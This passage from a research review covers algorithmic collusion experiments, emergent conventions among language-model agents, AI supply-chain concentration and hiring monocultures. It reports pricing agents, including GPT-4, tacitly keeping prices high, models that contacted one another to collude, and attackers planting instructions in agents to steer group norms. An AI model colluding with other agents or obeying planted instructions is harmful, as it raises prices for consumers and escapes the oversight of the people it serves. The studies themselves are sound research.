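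Several research teams have tried to produce such results in simulated markets and games, where they control what each program knows and whether it can communicate. This lets them rule out a secret agreement, which is much harder to do with pricing software in a real market.

### Programs that learn to charge more

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market, usually with two firms. Two competing companies that sell similar checks on tenants, for example, would each keep prices low for fear of losing customers to the other. If they could act as one company, they would charge the monopoly price and both earn more. The programs had no instruction to cooperate, no prior knowledge of the market and no way to communicate.

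Each program used Q-learning, a method of trial and error:

1. The program keeps a table of estimates. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, present and future, from charging a particular price after a particular recent history of prices.
2. In most rounds, the program charges the price with the highest estimate. In the rest it picks a price at random, so that it keeps learning about the alternatives.
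3. When it sees the round's profit, it updates the cell it used. The new estimate is (1 − *α*) × the old estimate + *α* × (profit + *δ* × the best estimate for the next round). Here *α* is the weight on new experience and *δ* is the weight on the future.

Suppose the old estimate is 100, the round's profit is 12 and the best estimate for the next round is 110. If *α* is 0.1 and *δ* is 0.95, the new estimate is 90 + 0.1 × (12 + 104.5) = 101.65. The estimate rises because the price did slightly better than expected. The rule does not include the other firm's interests.

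A profit index shows how far the firms have moved from competition towards monopoly. It is the observed profit minus the competitive profit, divided by the difference between the monopoly and competitive profits. If a firm would earn 20 under competition and 40 under monopoly, and it earns 36, the index is 16/20 = 0.8.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and let the programs play until their behaviour settled. Prices consistently ended up well above the competitive level, though typically somewhat below the monopoly price. Adding competitors weakened the effect, but it was still substantial with three or four firms. When one program cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to their old prices. The programs had no explicit agreement, which is what competition law typically targets.

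The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, although prices began to rise much earlier. A firm that changed its price every hour would take almost 23 years to play 200,000 rounds. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most of the research uses Q-learning, although there is no evidence that firms widely use it to set prices.

*Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes experiments with newer learning programs. In one, the programs learned to keep prices high sooner than older ones did, but profits fell quickly as the number of firms grew. With ten firms, they were only slightly above the competitive level. When researchers paired a newer program with an older one, the newer one exploited the older instead of colluding with it.

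### Threats or habits

Under Calvano and colleagues' definition, firms that charge high prices are colluding only if a scheme of rewards and punishments makes undercutting unprofitable. The programs might instead have charged high prices because they failed to find a more profitable price. In an earlier simulation by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak, programs with no memory of the past could not punish rivals, yet they held back their output, which raises prices, even more than programs that could remember.

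*Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that later research calls the two cases "genuine" and "spurious" collusion. The paper analyses Q-learning programs that eventually stop experimenting and derives conditions under which high prices then lock in, with any number of firms. It also derives a lower limit on the probability that high prices emerge.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) replicated the original market and found that prices rose again, but that the threat of punishment did not explain why. Calvano and colleagues had tested for punishment by having one program undercut the other for a single round. The replication confirmed that this loses money in 92 per cent of pairs. It also calculated the best possible departure from the usual prices, assuming that the other program kept to its strategy. This would have raised profits by an average of 17.5 per cent, but the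 programs never tried it, so prices stayed high.

The replication also paired programs that had learned in separate runs, after switching off their learning. Coordination fell by 80 per cent, apparently because each program had learned behaviour suited to one particular partner.

Customers pay the same price whether threats or habit keep it high, but the difference matters to a regulator. An investigator can look for threats in how the software responds to a price cut. If habit keeps prices high, a rival with better software or an order to replace the programs might bring them down. That would count against the leverage claim, unless the replacements learned to charge high prices too.

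*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) challenges what it describes as the prevailing view among economists, that spurious collusion can be set aside because firms would soon drop software that misses profits. That view seems overstated, since a firm has to notice the missing profit before it can act, and a manager whose software already earns well above the competitive level may not look for more.

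### Agents that follow written instructions

Language models need no long training in a particular market, so one of the doubts about Q-learning does not apply to them. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market. Each run lasted 300 rounds, and in every round an agent received up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. Its main instruction was to maximise the user's long-run profit. It was not told that its competitor was a program, and the two could communicate only through prices.

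The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One repeated the point about profit and warned against "actions which undermine profitability". The other allowed risky or aggressive experiments and included a hint that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both produced prices above the competitive level. With the profit wording, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level. Even without the hint, agents with the profit wording answered yes in all 20 trials when the researchers asked whether a lower price usually sells more.

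Fish and colleagues give average prices and profits for several other versions, from which it is easy to calculate the profit index.

| Agents or benchmark | Average price | Average profit | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full competition | 1.47 | 22.29 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2, profit wording | 1.79 | 27.19 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4, undercutting wording, told to prefer earlier profit | 1.69 | 28.25 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4, undercutting wording | 1.69 | 28.62 | 0.55 |
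| Monopoly | 1.92 | 33.75 | 1 |

The GPT-5.2 runs date from February 2026, two years after the original runs. The newer model still set prices well above the competitive level, though it earned less than GPT-4 had with the same prompt wording. A follow-up by the same team found that models from Anthropic and Google also tend to do this, to varying degrees.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues examined the agents' written plans. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then went back to early rounds of the saved runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by about 5 per cent of the monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. Erasing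 the agent's other notes may also have affected prices, but the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions, which suggests that the content of the notes had an influence.

These results suggest that changing the wording of instructions is a promising way to intervene, but a regulator would have trouble using it. In theory, sellers who care less about the future should collude less, because the threat of a later price war matters less to them. Yet telling the agents to prefer earlier profit hardly changed the price, and their plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. Wording made a large difference in a separate auction experiment, where bidders kept 11.5 per cent of an item's value as profit when the instructions stressed that lower bids cost less, but only 0.6 per cent when they stressed that higher bids win more often. A regulator who wanted to prescribe wording would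 therefore have to test it in each kind of market.

When an agent with the profit wording faced one with the undercutting wording, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the undercutting agent earned more. Competing firms that noticed this might switch to the undercutting wording, which would bring prices partway down.

In these markets, whoever writes the instructions helps to set the price, possibly without knowing it, so Baronchelli's claim that the terms agents settle into have "no author" is an exaggeration here. Fish and colleagues point out that a merchant might even ask the model whether it would collude. When they asked ChatGPT, the answer was no. Under Thompson's tests for officials, a merchant who relied on that answer could fairly plead ignorance, at least the first time. The excuse is weaker once experiments like these are widely known. Daniel Glad, an American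 antitrust official, told lawyers in 2026 that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

The simulated market was simple, and no human manager looked at the prices. The simulation also left out private messages, which could make collusion worse. Fish and colleagues cite a test by the company Andon Labs in which models that could contact one another did so to collude.

### A preference that appears only in company

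Sellers always have some reason to want high prices, so it is not very surprising when their programs arrive at them. A convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, is a better test of whether a group can develop a preference that none of its members started with. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 agents play a naming game.

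At each step, the researchers picked two agents at random, and each agent chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five interactions but was not told that it belonged to a group. All agents in a group ran on the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama.

Every group settled on a single letter. Groups running on three of the four models did so within 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Some letters won far more often than others, even though no letter was more useful than another.

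The researchers traced the cause in a smaller game with only the letters Q and M. In 10,000 trials, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is consistent with chance. After their first choice, agents almost always repeated a letter that had matched their partner's and almost always switched from one that hadn't, whichever letter it was. But after two failures, an agent that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while an agent that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Differences like this gave M a small lead by the third interaction. Agents then met M more often in successful matches and so chose it more often, until the whole group used it.

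Baronchelli concludes that someone could inspect every agent and miss the preference that ends up governing the group. This is true if the inspection covers only each agent's first choice. But in a sense each agent had the bias all along, and it appeared only after certain experiences, so an auditor could find it by giving a single agent invented histories. That is easy with two letters and two past dealings. With ten letters, each dealing has 100 possible combinations of choices, so a memory of five dealings can take ten billion forms, and it would be much quicker to run the group and see what happens.

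The worry for the tenant is that screening agents that each pass a bias test could still develop a shared habit of marking down people like her. The study doesn't show this, since it used letters of the alphabet. Ashery and colleagues say researchers still need to try the experiment with norms about gender and race, and with groups that mix different models. How much mixing helps would depend on how similar commercial models already are.

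### How many dissenters it takes

Groups generally kept a letter once they had settled on it. To test how firmly they held to it, Ashery and colleagues added a committed minority of agents that always used the other letter. Everyone switched if the minority was large enough; otherwise, the group remained mixed.

In an earlier experiment with people, the threshold was 25 per cent. For the AI agents, it ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent, a majority. The threshold depended on the model and on the letter, and was higher for letters that groups tended to choose anyway. Llama 3.1 groups that started with the less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

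A government could use a committed minority to intervene if it is allowed to place agents in the network. For example, a public housing body could run agents that always use the fairer format for tenants' records. If the threshold were 2 per cent, this might change the whole market without any orders to letting agents. If it were 67 per cent, the housing body would need to run most of the agents in the market, and passing a law would be simpler. Because thresholds varied so much, the body would have to measure the threshold in its own market before relying on a committed minority.

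There are other reasons for caution. Both letters were equally useful in the game, whereas existing software might make the old tenant format more convenient. Agents in the game also had to deal with whichever partner the researchers assigned, but letting agents could refuse to deal with a housing body that insisted on its own format. The Llama 3.1 groups suggest that a change can reverse once the pressure stops if the model is biased towards the old convention, so a brief switch would not refute the leverage claim.

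A low threshold is just as useful to a fraudster. Ashery and colleagues warn that attackers could plant instructions in agents to push a group towards a norm the attackers want. A network that one well-meaning public body can easily correct may therefore need rules about who else can join.

### Unequal agents

In the naming game, all members of a group had equal ability. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) looked at what happens when some people have better agents than others. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then haggled with one another on the company's Slack, with $100 each to spend and no human help.

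Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in their belongings and exchanged them.

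Opus agents sold the same item for an average of $2.68 more than Haiku agents did, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect, so people with Haiku apparently could not make up the difference that way.

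Employees rated the deals made by Opus and Haiku as almost equally fair, and Anthropic reports that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The survey showed them their results from all four markets, which contradicts Baronchelli's explanation that they could not see the deal they might have got. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. With so few people, that split could be chance, but it could also mean that some of them noticed a difference. A real customer would see only one result, so would probably find it harder to tell.

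The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that makes the agents, and the sums were small. Anthropic had also decided who got which model, so the source of the gap was obvious. The experiment is therefore poor evidence for the dispersal of power. It is more useful on responsibility, because someone who doesn't know she got a bad deal has no reason to complain. A right to appeal would not help her much unless somebody else compared how well the agents bargain.

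Some people will have no AI agent to write for them, which could put them at a disadvantage when AI systems make choices. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked language models to choose between products, or between academic papers, using descriptions written by people and by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models mostly favoured the GPT descriptions, and did so more than human judges did. If the human judges had shown an equally strong preference, the models might simply have been rewarding better writing. Laurito and colleagues suggest that AI systems with a say in economic decisions could discriminate against humans in general.

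The first version of the original study's title described models as favouring "their own" text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses the results and finds no detectable sign that models favour their own writing over that of other models. A shared taste would be worse for a tenant who writes her own letters to landlords, because she could meet the same disadvantage wherever she applies, although no landlord intended it. If each model favoured only its own text, a landlord with a different model might treat her letter more kindly. However, the experiment did not involve housing, and the models it used, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now several generations old.

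### Simulated people and missing institutions

The pricing and naming experiments study how programs themselves behave. Other researchers use language models as substitutes for people, which lets them test a reform without first persuading a platform to adopt it. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tried several reforms on a simulated social network and found limited or mixed gains. Lazar points out that a chief executive can change the feed, but if real users behave like the simulated ones, changing it might not produce a healthier debate.

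*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) reports more encouraging results. The researchers, at least one of whom works at Meta, showed real posts from X to 13,835 simulated users. They tried adding verified news to the feed, placing it more prominently and linking it to celebrities. All three increased engagement with news, and prominent placement had the largest effect. The effect of adding news was in the same direction as in an experiment on people, and of similar size for the amount of news added.

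The two studies may be compatible, since it is easier to get people to engage with more news than to repair public debate, and the comparison with real people covered only one of the three changes. The naming game is another reason to be cautious about both studies. If groups of language models acquire preferences that their members did not show at first, a simulated public may lean one way for reasons unrelated to people. Ashery and colleagues say that their findings, if confirmed, call for extra care in using such agents to simulate human societies.

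In an interview with Hendrix (2025), in *Seeing Like a Platform*, Petter Törnberg himself described what this way of thinking can miss. He explained that such simulations aim to be as simple as possible, much as a few rules for each bird can reproduce the movements of a flock. Unlike a flock, however, a platform has an owner, and it controls the flow of information between its users and can shape their behaviour in ways they seldom notice. He also said that he and his co-author Justus Uitermark had found that Wikipedia, often cited as proof that a crowd can organise itself, works largely because it has many rules and a good deal of bureaucracy.

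These experiments therefore show that prices can rise and conventions can form without anyone planning it, but they are much weaker evidence about how far authorities could change such results. In every one of them, the researchers could have changed the result at any time by rewriting the instructions, replacing the model or stopping the run. Real authorities have less control, but they also have tools that the simulations leave out, such as customer complaints and the power to demand documents.

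To test how much leverage a regulator has, researchers could put one inside the simulation, with a small staff and incomplete information, and let the firms adapt to its orders. Fish and colleagues cite a study that partly does this, in which Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest examine how an online marketplace could be designed to reduce the harm from Q-learning programs that keep prices high. There, the marketplace's owner is the regulator, and it may have its own reasons to want high prices.

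## Measurements of who holds power in the AI industry

The researchers who ran these simulations knew who could change the result because they had built the markets. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the AI industry. Companies announce some deals and keep others confidential, so anyone measuring how widely power over AI is spread has to piece the connections together.

### A map of the AI supply chain

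In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used public documents to trace dealings between organisations in the AI industry. They started with 36 providers of general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and Mistral. For each month since November 2022, their software searched Google for each provider's name with words such as "partnership" or "acquisition", and saved the pages it could open. They then ran a language model over every page twice to record which organisations had dealings, of what kind, and who supplied whom. This identified about 9,700 organisations in more than 13,000 documents. When the researchers checked 50 of the records against their sources, 45 were correct in all five details and one was wrong in a single detail. They could not check the other four.

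To measure concentration, they kept only established ties between companies, which left 3,677 companies. The tenth with the most ties held 80 per cent of the total. They also calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge markets:

1. Work out each company's share of all the ties.
2. Square each share and add up the squares. This sum is the index.
3. Divide 1 by the index to get the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same result.

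If four companies each have a quarter of the ties, the index is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. If one has 70 per cent and the other three have 10 per cent each, the index is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, so the four are about as concentrated as two companies with equal shares (1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9).

| Ties counted | Companies | Share held by the top tenth | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
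| Investment | 2,020 | 72.8% | 83.1 |
| Supply of goods and services | 1,705 | 79.2% | 39.7 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38.2 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Computing hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18.4 |

Cen and colleagues call the supply chain highly concentrated, but a competition lawyer might disagree. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when the index is above 0.18, which corresponds to fewer than six equal companies. The index for computing hardware is only 0.054. However, this comparison understates concentration, because each row of the table combines many different markets. Counting ties can also miss chokepoints, since a company could be the only maker of an indispensable component and still hold few of the ties in computing hardware. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips, is not among the fifteen companies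 with the most ties. Cen and colleagues expect that they would have found more concentration if they had weighted companies by revenue.

The choice of starting points has the opposite effect. All fifteen of the best-connected companies are among the 36 that the software searched for by name, and such a search is likely to find more of a company's links. In computing hardware, Nvidia has links to 165 organisations outside its own cluster of the network, while its rival AMD has 48, but Nvidia was one of the 36 and AMD was not. Cen and colleagues acknowledge the bias. Yet they also take the figure of 27.6 for models as a sign of fairly good coverage because it is below 36, although the search may have partly produced that figure.

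Press coverage also affects the measurements. The researchers counted a tie once for every month in which a document mentioned it, so Microsoft's investment in OpenAI counts 48 times. A screening firm's rental of a model may get no coverage and so not be counted.

Comparisons among the 36 are fairer because the software ran the same searches for each. Nvidia had 1,163 ties, and xAI, in fifteenth place, had 206. So the industry probably has a few dominant hubs, which network mathematics alone could not establish, but the exact figures depend heavily on the method.

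### Whether concentration is rising

The number of companies on the map grew steadily between December 2022 and June 2026. The share of ties held by the top tenth of companies fell in the first year and then rose, as did the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all companies are equal and 1 when one has everything. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is increasing. But they also report a rise in the equivalent number of equal companies, which by itself means less concentration.

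As an industry grows, the gap between large and small companies can widen even as the largest company becomes less dominant. Suppose an industry has ten companies, and one has half the ties while the other nine share the rest equally. The top tenth, which is that one company, holds 50 per cent of the ties, and the industry is as concentrated as one with 3.6 equal companies. A few years later there are 100 companies. Ten of them have 8 per cent of the ties each, and the other 90 share the remaining 20 per cent equally. The top tenth now holds 80 per cent, but the industry is only as concentrated as one with about 15.5 equal companies.

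The two trends present different problems for a legislature. If one company's share is growing, a competition authority knows which company to investigate. A law covering ten companies makes more sense if the gap between those ten and everyone else is widening.

Counting the large companies also overstates their independence. Ten companies that own parts of one another and rely on one another's orders may behave like fewer than ten. Cen and colleagues trace one loop that starts and ends with Microsoft. Microsoft invested in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that is a founding partner of the investment firm MGX. MGX invested in OpenAI, which has promised to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft.

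### Concentrated upstream, dispersed downstream

Cen and colleagues describe control gathering upstream, among companies near the start of a supply chain, while use and risk spread rapidly downstream, among those nearer the final user. Suppose one laboratory supplies 100 screening firms and each firm serves 500 letting agents. The laboratory can alter how 50,000 agents treat their tenants, which is a great deal of concentrated power by Lazar's measure. But it knows nothing about any particular tenant, and the agents and screening firms decide most of what happens to that tenant.

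The claim that power is dispersed is therefore false for the model but largely true for the refusal. People who disagree about whether AI is centralised are often describing different stages of the same process.

Cen and colleagues also ranked organisations with a score that places suppliers above their customers. TSMC came first, followed by other chip and data centre companies. The United States, India and American federal agencies came at the bottom because they mostly buy. The ranking is a poor guide to power, since some of the customers at the bottom can pass laws. For example, the data include a plan by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2026 if Nvidia was allowed to sell its H200 processors in China. Governments controlled whether Nvidia, the industry's most valuable supplier, could make those sales.

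### Suppliers that give up control

A company that publishes a model's parameters gives up much of its upstream power. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models, mostly through Hugging Face. Total downloads across the United States, China and Europe rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026. Downloads are a crude measure of use, because automated tests download the same small models repeatedly, while a company may download a model once and use it to serve thousands of customers.

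*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44.0 per cent of research papers in 2026 that used a single family of models used an open-weight one. Scientists probably care more than most users about being able to inspect a model, so the share among businesses may be lower.

Most of these copies come from two model families. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 942 million downloads by March 2026, and Meta's Llama had 476 million, which together make up about 70 per cent of the total. The squares of their two shares alone add up to about 0.27, so downloads are more concentrated than if four families had equal shares, which would give 0.25. These positions can change quickly, however. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Meta supplied 37.4 per cent of the output from the leading open models in January 2025, but a year later none of its models was in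 the top ten.

Alibaba also gets less power from its share than a company that rents out a model would. It cannot raise the price of a copy that someone already has, see what the owner does with it or switch it off. But it chooses how to train the next version, which affects other people's products because 69 per cent of the new adaptations on Hugging Face in February 2026 were based on Qwen.

This supports RAND's view that rules for a few leading laboratories would miss much of the system. But roughly three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Anyone running one of the largest open models for many customers usually has to rent computers, and the company that owns them could still refuse to provide them.

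How much this weakens a regulator also depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the lag was about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and expected it to shrink quickly. Since then DeepSeek has narrowed the gap, while Meta's Llama 4 fell short of expectations. The estimate is too old to describe today's models. But with a lag of that size, a government that stopped every closed laboratory from offering a dangerous capability would only delay its arrival, gaining 5 to 22 months to prepare before an open model offered it.

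### What large outages reveal

Maps show who deals with whom, but not how much a customer depends on its supplier. Accidents sometimes reveal that dependence. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, which Microsoft estimated was less than 1 per cent of the world's total. Airlines still cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments, because many of CrowdStrike's customers were large organisations that ran essential services.

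On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia left software unable to find the address of one of the company's databases. Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, several banks and many other businesses had trouble for much of the day. These otherwise unrelated businesses all rented computing from Amazon, directly or through a supplier.

AI companies depend on the same kinds of hubs, though neither accident began with an AI system. Each accident roughly amounted to removing the best-connected nodes from a network, as Albert and colleagues did in their simulation. Many services that looked independent failed together, and few could switch to another supplier in time, so the hubs were chokepoints for several hours. The outages don't show that the hubs would be chokepoints for a year. A bank that cannot leave Amazon within hours might be able to do so in eighteen months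 if it had a good enough reason.

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in about an hour and a half, but computers that had already crashed could not receive the correction. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, which took some organisations days. A regulator that orders an upstream supplier to stop may have the same problem, because even if the supplier obeys at once, the harm downstream can continue until technicians have visited every customer.

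Responsibility for the outages was unusually easy to assign. Millions of screens went blue or thousands of apps stopped at the same moment, so people knew within hours which company had caused the problem. But if a shared model wrongly rejects one applicant in twenty, nothing visibly fails, and the rejected applicants have no reason to suspect that they have anything in common.

### When many employers use the same judge

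In a monoculture, many nominally independent decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can kill a whole field of identical crops. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides rare evidence of how this works in practice, using records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for 156 employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications between December 2018 and December 2022.

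Applicants played up to 16 short online games designed to measure traits such as readiness to take risks, processing speed and trust. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from other people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers treated any score below 0.5 as "do not recommend". About 42 per cent of applications scored below 0.5, and a human was unlikely to look at them again.

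Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were not recommended for any. If each decision had been made independently at the average recommendation rate, only about one person in 6,000 would have received no recommendations. That rough comparison exaggerates the effect of the shared software, because some applicants suit few jobs and would do badly with any recruiter. Bommasani and colleagues also examined an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. The pattern of repeated rejections in that experiment was very close to what independent decisions would produce. But the researchers had invented those applicants, who probably varied less than real ones, so it is still unclear how much of the 4 per cent is due to monoculture.

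Forty-two of the models screened applicants for more than one company, so a rejection by one company guaranteed a rejection by another that used the same model. Pymetrics also stored applicants' game results and reused them for 330 days, so someone who played badly because of a cold could have that result count against her when she applied to other employers during that time.

When Bommasani and colleagues ran every applicant through every model, each person got at least one recommendation. In a more realistic simulation, applicants had to send 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below one in 1,000. If decisions were independent, they would have needed only 10. This will matter much more to people who need a job by the end of the month than to people who can afford to keep applying.

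The philosopher Kathleen Creel, one of the leaders of that study, objects to monoculture in screening because it excludes the same people everywhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) examines her objection by asking who ends up with a job. The challenge is fair, because if 100 people compete for ten jobs, 90 will miss out whatever software the employers use. Creel's argument therefore needs an alternative that reduces exclusion without just moving it to other people. But over a working life, it matters whether the same 90 people miss out each time, and more varied methods could at least give some of them a job in later rounds.

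Employers can avoid the problem by choosing different suppliers only if the suppliers' models judge differently. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how much models differ on questions with no single right answer. They put 100 such requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. They used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning practically identical. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Models from DeepSeek and OpenAI used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

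The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. The study reported two main groups of answers, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models and found one dominant answer and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the new answers and in 90.2 per cent of a set from the original researchers, where the weaver had only a small share.

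Their more damaging criticism concerns the reference point for the similarity scale. Jiang and colleagues used 0.1 to 0.2, the range for answers to unrelated requests, but two answers to the same request will resemble each other even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72, about the bottom of the range that the original study reported between models. Some real similarity remains, since pairs from the original study passed a stricter threshold of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Neither team asked people the same questions, so most people may write about the river too. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, which is an easy remedy for users who know about it.

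*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes. It also simulated firms that ranked job applicants with one shared model, with several models from one company, or with models chosen at random. If models' mistakes overlap, an employer who switches to another company's model may turn away many of the same good applicants as before.

Monoculture therefore weakens the claim that power is dispersed, and a list of companies would not reveal this. The pymetrics data included 156 employers but far fewer independent judgments. Monoculture may also make problems easier to fix, since one correction to a shared model applies to every employer that uses it.

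### One rejected application

Suppose a warehouse company turns down an applicant. It bought its screening from a vendor, which rents a language model from a developer to read the application letters, and the model runs on a cloud company's computers. All four contributed to the rejection. The case is invented, but much of what follows about the employer and vendor comes from the pymetrics data.

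| Company | What it knows | What it can change | What it could fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The job, the applicant's name and the recommendation, but perhaps not the reason | This decision, by reading the application and inviting her to an interview | Relying on the recommendation, and the choice of staff as examples |
| Screening vendor | Her score, the threshold, and her results with its other clients | Her score, and the rules for every employer it serves | The scoring method, its tests for bias and its instructions to the model |
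| Model provider | How it trained the model, but probably little about this use | The model's behaviour for all its customers | Known faults in the model, and what it told the vendor about them |
| Cloud host | Who rents its computers, and almost nothing about hiring | Whether the service runs at all | Reliability and security |

Companies further upstream can affect more people but know less about each of them. The cloud host could immediately stop the screening of thousands of applicants, but it could not get this applicant an interview, which the employer could do with a phone call. The leverage claim therefore fails for this applicant, even if no company in the chain could make hiring fair for everyone.

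A phone call is less likely than it sounds, because positions in the pymetrics data received an average of 2,404 applications each, and employers bought the software to avoid reading them all. Employers influenced pymetrics' models mainly by choosing which current employees served as good examples. A manager who picked 50 people from a department with little variety may not have realised what the software would learn from them.

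Such ignorance persists because of what Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh called the accountability horizon in 2023. Cen and colleagues explain the term as each company's limited view of the supply chain beyond the companies it has contracts with. The employer and the model provider both deal with the vendor, so the employer may not know which model reads the letters, and the model provider may not know that the vendor screens warehouse workers.

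Singh later helped to show how this affects a model's answers. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before a user's request and that takes priority over it. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model provider writes one layer of these instructions and the businesses that build on the model add others. Each company usually sees only its own layer, and the user sees none. One prompt that Microsoft suggested to its customers included an instruction to decline requests to reveal the model's rules.

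Neumann and colleagues tested six commercial models with descriptions of 50 groups of people, including religious groups, people with disabilities and former trade union members. They put each description in either the system prompt or the user's message, then asked the models to describe groups or allocate resources in 40 scenarios. All six models described groups with more bias when the information was in the system prompt, and the difference grew with model size. In the allocation tasks, putting the information in the system prompt could also move the rankings further from those the model produced without the information.

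The model might therefore treat an applicant differently if her past union membership appears in the vendor's hidden instructions than if she mentions it in her letter. This cause can go unnoticed even if nobody is trying to conceal it. The applicant cannot see the instructions, and the employer probably can't either. The vendor can see them but may not know that where the information appears matters. The provider could test for the effect in general, but it doesn't see what the vendor wrote.

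*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a company at the end of such a chain may not know about a risk. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may not realise that they have created the risk, or the risk may arise only when several components work together. Better disclosure would help with the first problem. The other two require someone to test the assembled system, and it is not obvious who should be responsible for that.

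*The Ethics of AI Value Chains* (Attard-Frost and Widder, 2024) describes a study by David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus of the work of 27 AI engineers. Cen and colleagues summarise its finding as a tendency for people to accept responsibility only for the components they directly control, which can leave harm elsewhere in the chain unattended. Widder and Nafus also found that guidelines for responsible AI tend to assume more central control than engineers have. The sample is too small to show how common the attitude is, but it is easy to understand, since an engineer who improves a model's grammar has no practical way to track how a warehouse company uses it in hiring.

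*No One to Blame* (2026) goes further and lists nine categories of conditions under which, it argues, nobody can be held accountable for an AI system. Supply chains that cross organisations are one of its themes. The list of obstacles is useful, but the claim that nobody can be held accountable is too strong for the warehouse case, because each of the four companies made identifiable choices. Thompson's questions about what each official knew and could have done apply to companies too. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* similarly proposes that responsibility should follow each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The vendor would then bear much of the responsibility, because it knows the scoring method, writes the instructions and can change both. How far the law already requires this is a separate question.

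Whom the applicant should ask also depends on what she needs. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it in future. The employer can reconsider her. The vendor can delete an old game result that would otherwise carry over to the next employer. Either could pay compensation. Preventing the same harm to others may require changing the model or the instructions around it. A single complaints desk at the employer would handle only some of these remedies, and she might never learn about the others.

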